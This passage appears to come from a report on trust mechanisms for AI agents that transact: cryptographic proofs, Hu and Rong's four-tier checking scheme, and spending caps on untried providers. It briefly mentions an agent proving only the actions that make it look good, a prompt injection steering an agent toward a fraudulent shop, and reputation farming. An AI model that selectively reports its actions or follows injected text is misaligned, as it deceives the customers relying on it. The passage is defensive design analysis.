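A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model or the customer's data. It removes the need to trust a chip maker or a validator. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, say such proofs require a lot of computation, but give no measurements. They add that an attacker could overload a system by sending it proofs that take a lot of computation to verify, and that an agent could prove only the actions that make it look good.

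Hardware and cryptographic proofs establish that a computation took place as described. If a prompt injection led an agent to recommend a fraudulent shop, the proof would still be valid, because the stated model did make the recommendation. Proofs also cannot show that a translation reads well or that a parcel arrived, so customers would still need ratings for those.

### Limiting what a good score can unlock

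Hu and Rong compare six grounds for trusting an agent: reputation, deposits, proof, the agent's description of itself, a credential from a third party, and constraints on what the agent can do. They conclude that none is enough alone. An agent's self-description takes almost no effort to produce or fake. A credential is harder to fake, but the issuer may be careless or slow to withdraw it. Constraints, such as a spending limit or an isolated environment for running code, protect the customer even when every other signal is false, but they also restrict honest agents.

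They propose four levels of checking:

| Level | Typical use | What the agent must provide or accept |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Public queries and drafts | Self-description, any credentials, read-only access |
| T1 | Small, reversible payments | Signed requests, a small refundable deposit, a minimum reputation |
| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Proof or several validators, a deposit to match the worst loss, narrow permissions |
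| T3 | Critical or life-critical work | All of these, plus human approval and limits that nobody can override |

At T2, reputation may help rank the eligible agents but cannot replace proof. This rule removes much of the reward for earning a good record on small jobs and then cheating on a large one. The scheme rests on a design argument without experiments, and it does not specify who assigns an action to a level. An attacker could also split one large theft into many small payments that each qualify for T1, unless the limits apply to the total.

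A score like Anduin's would also be stronger if each buyer limited its combined spending on untried providers to 2% of its past total. In Ramji and colleagues' data, the largest buyer could then lose at most $252 to fake providers, less than the $291 it cost to take first place on that buyer's list. A buyer who had spent $5 could still spend 10 cents on untried providers, enough for ten typical x402 payments. If the attacker already controlled one of the buyer's known providers, first place might cost only fees, but the buyer's loss to untried providers would still be at most 2% of its past spending.
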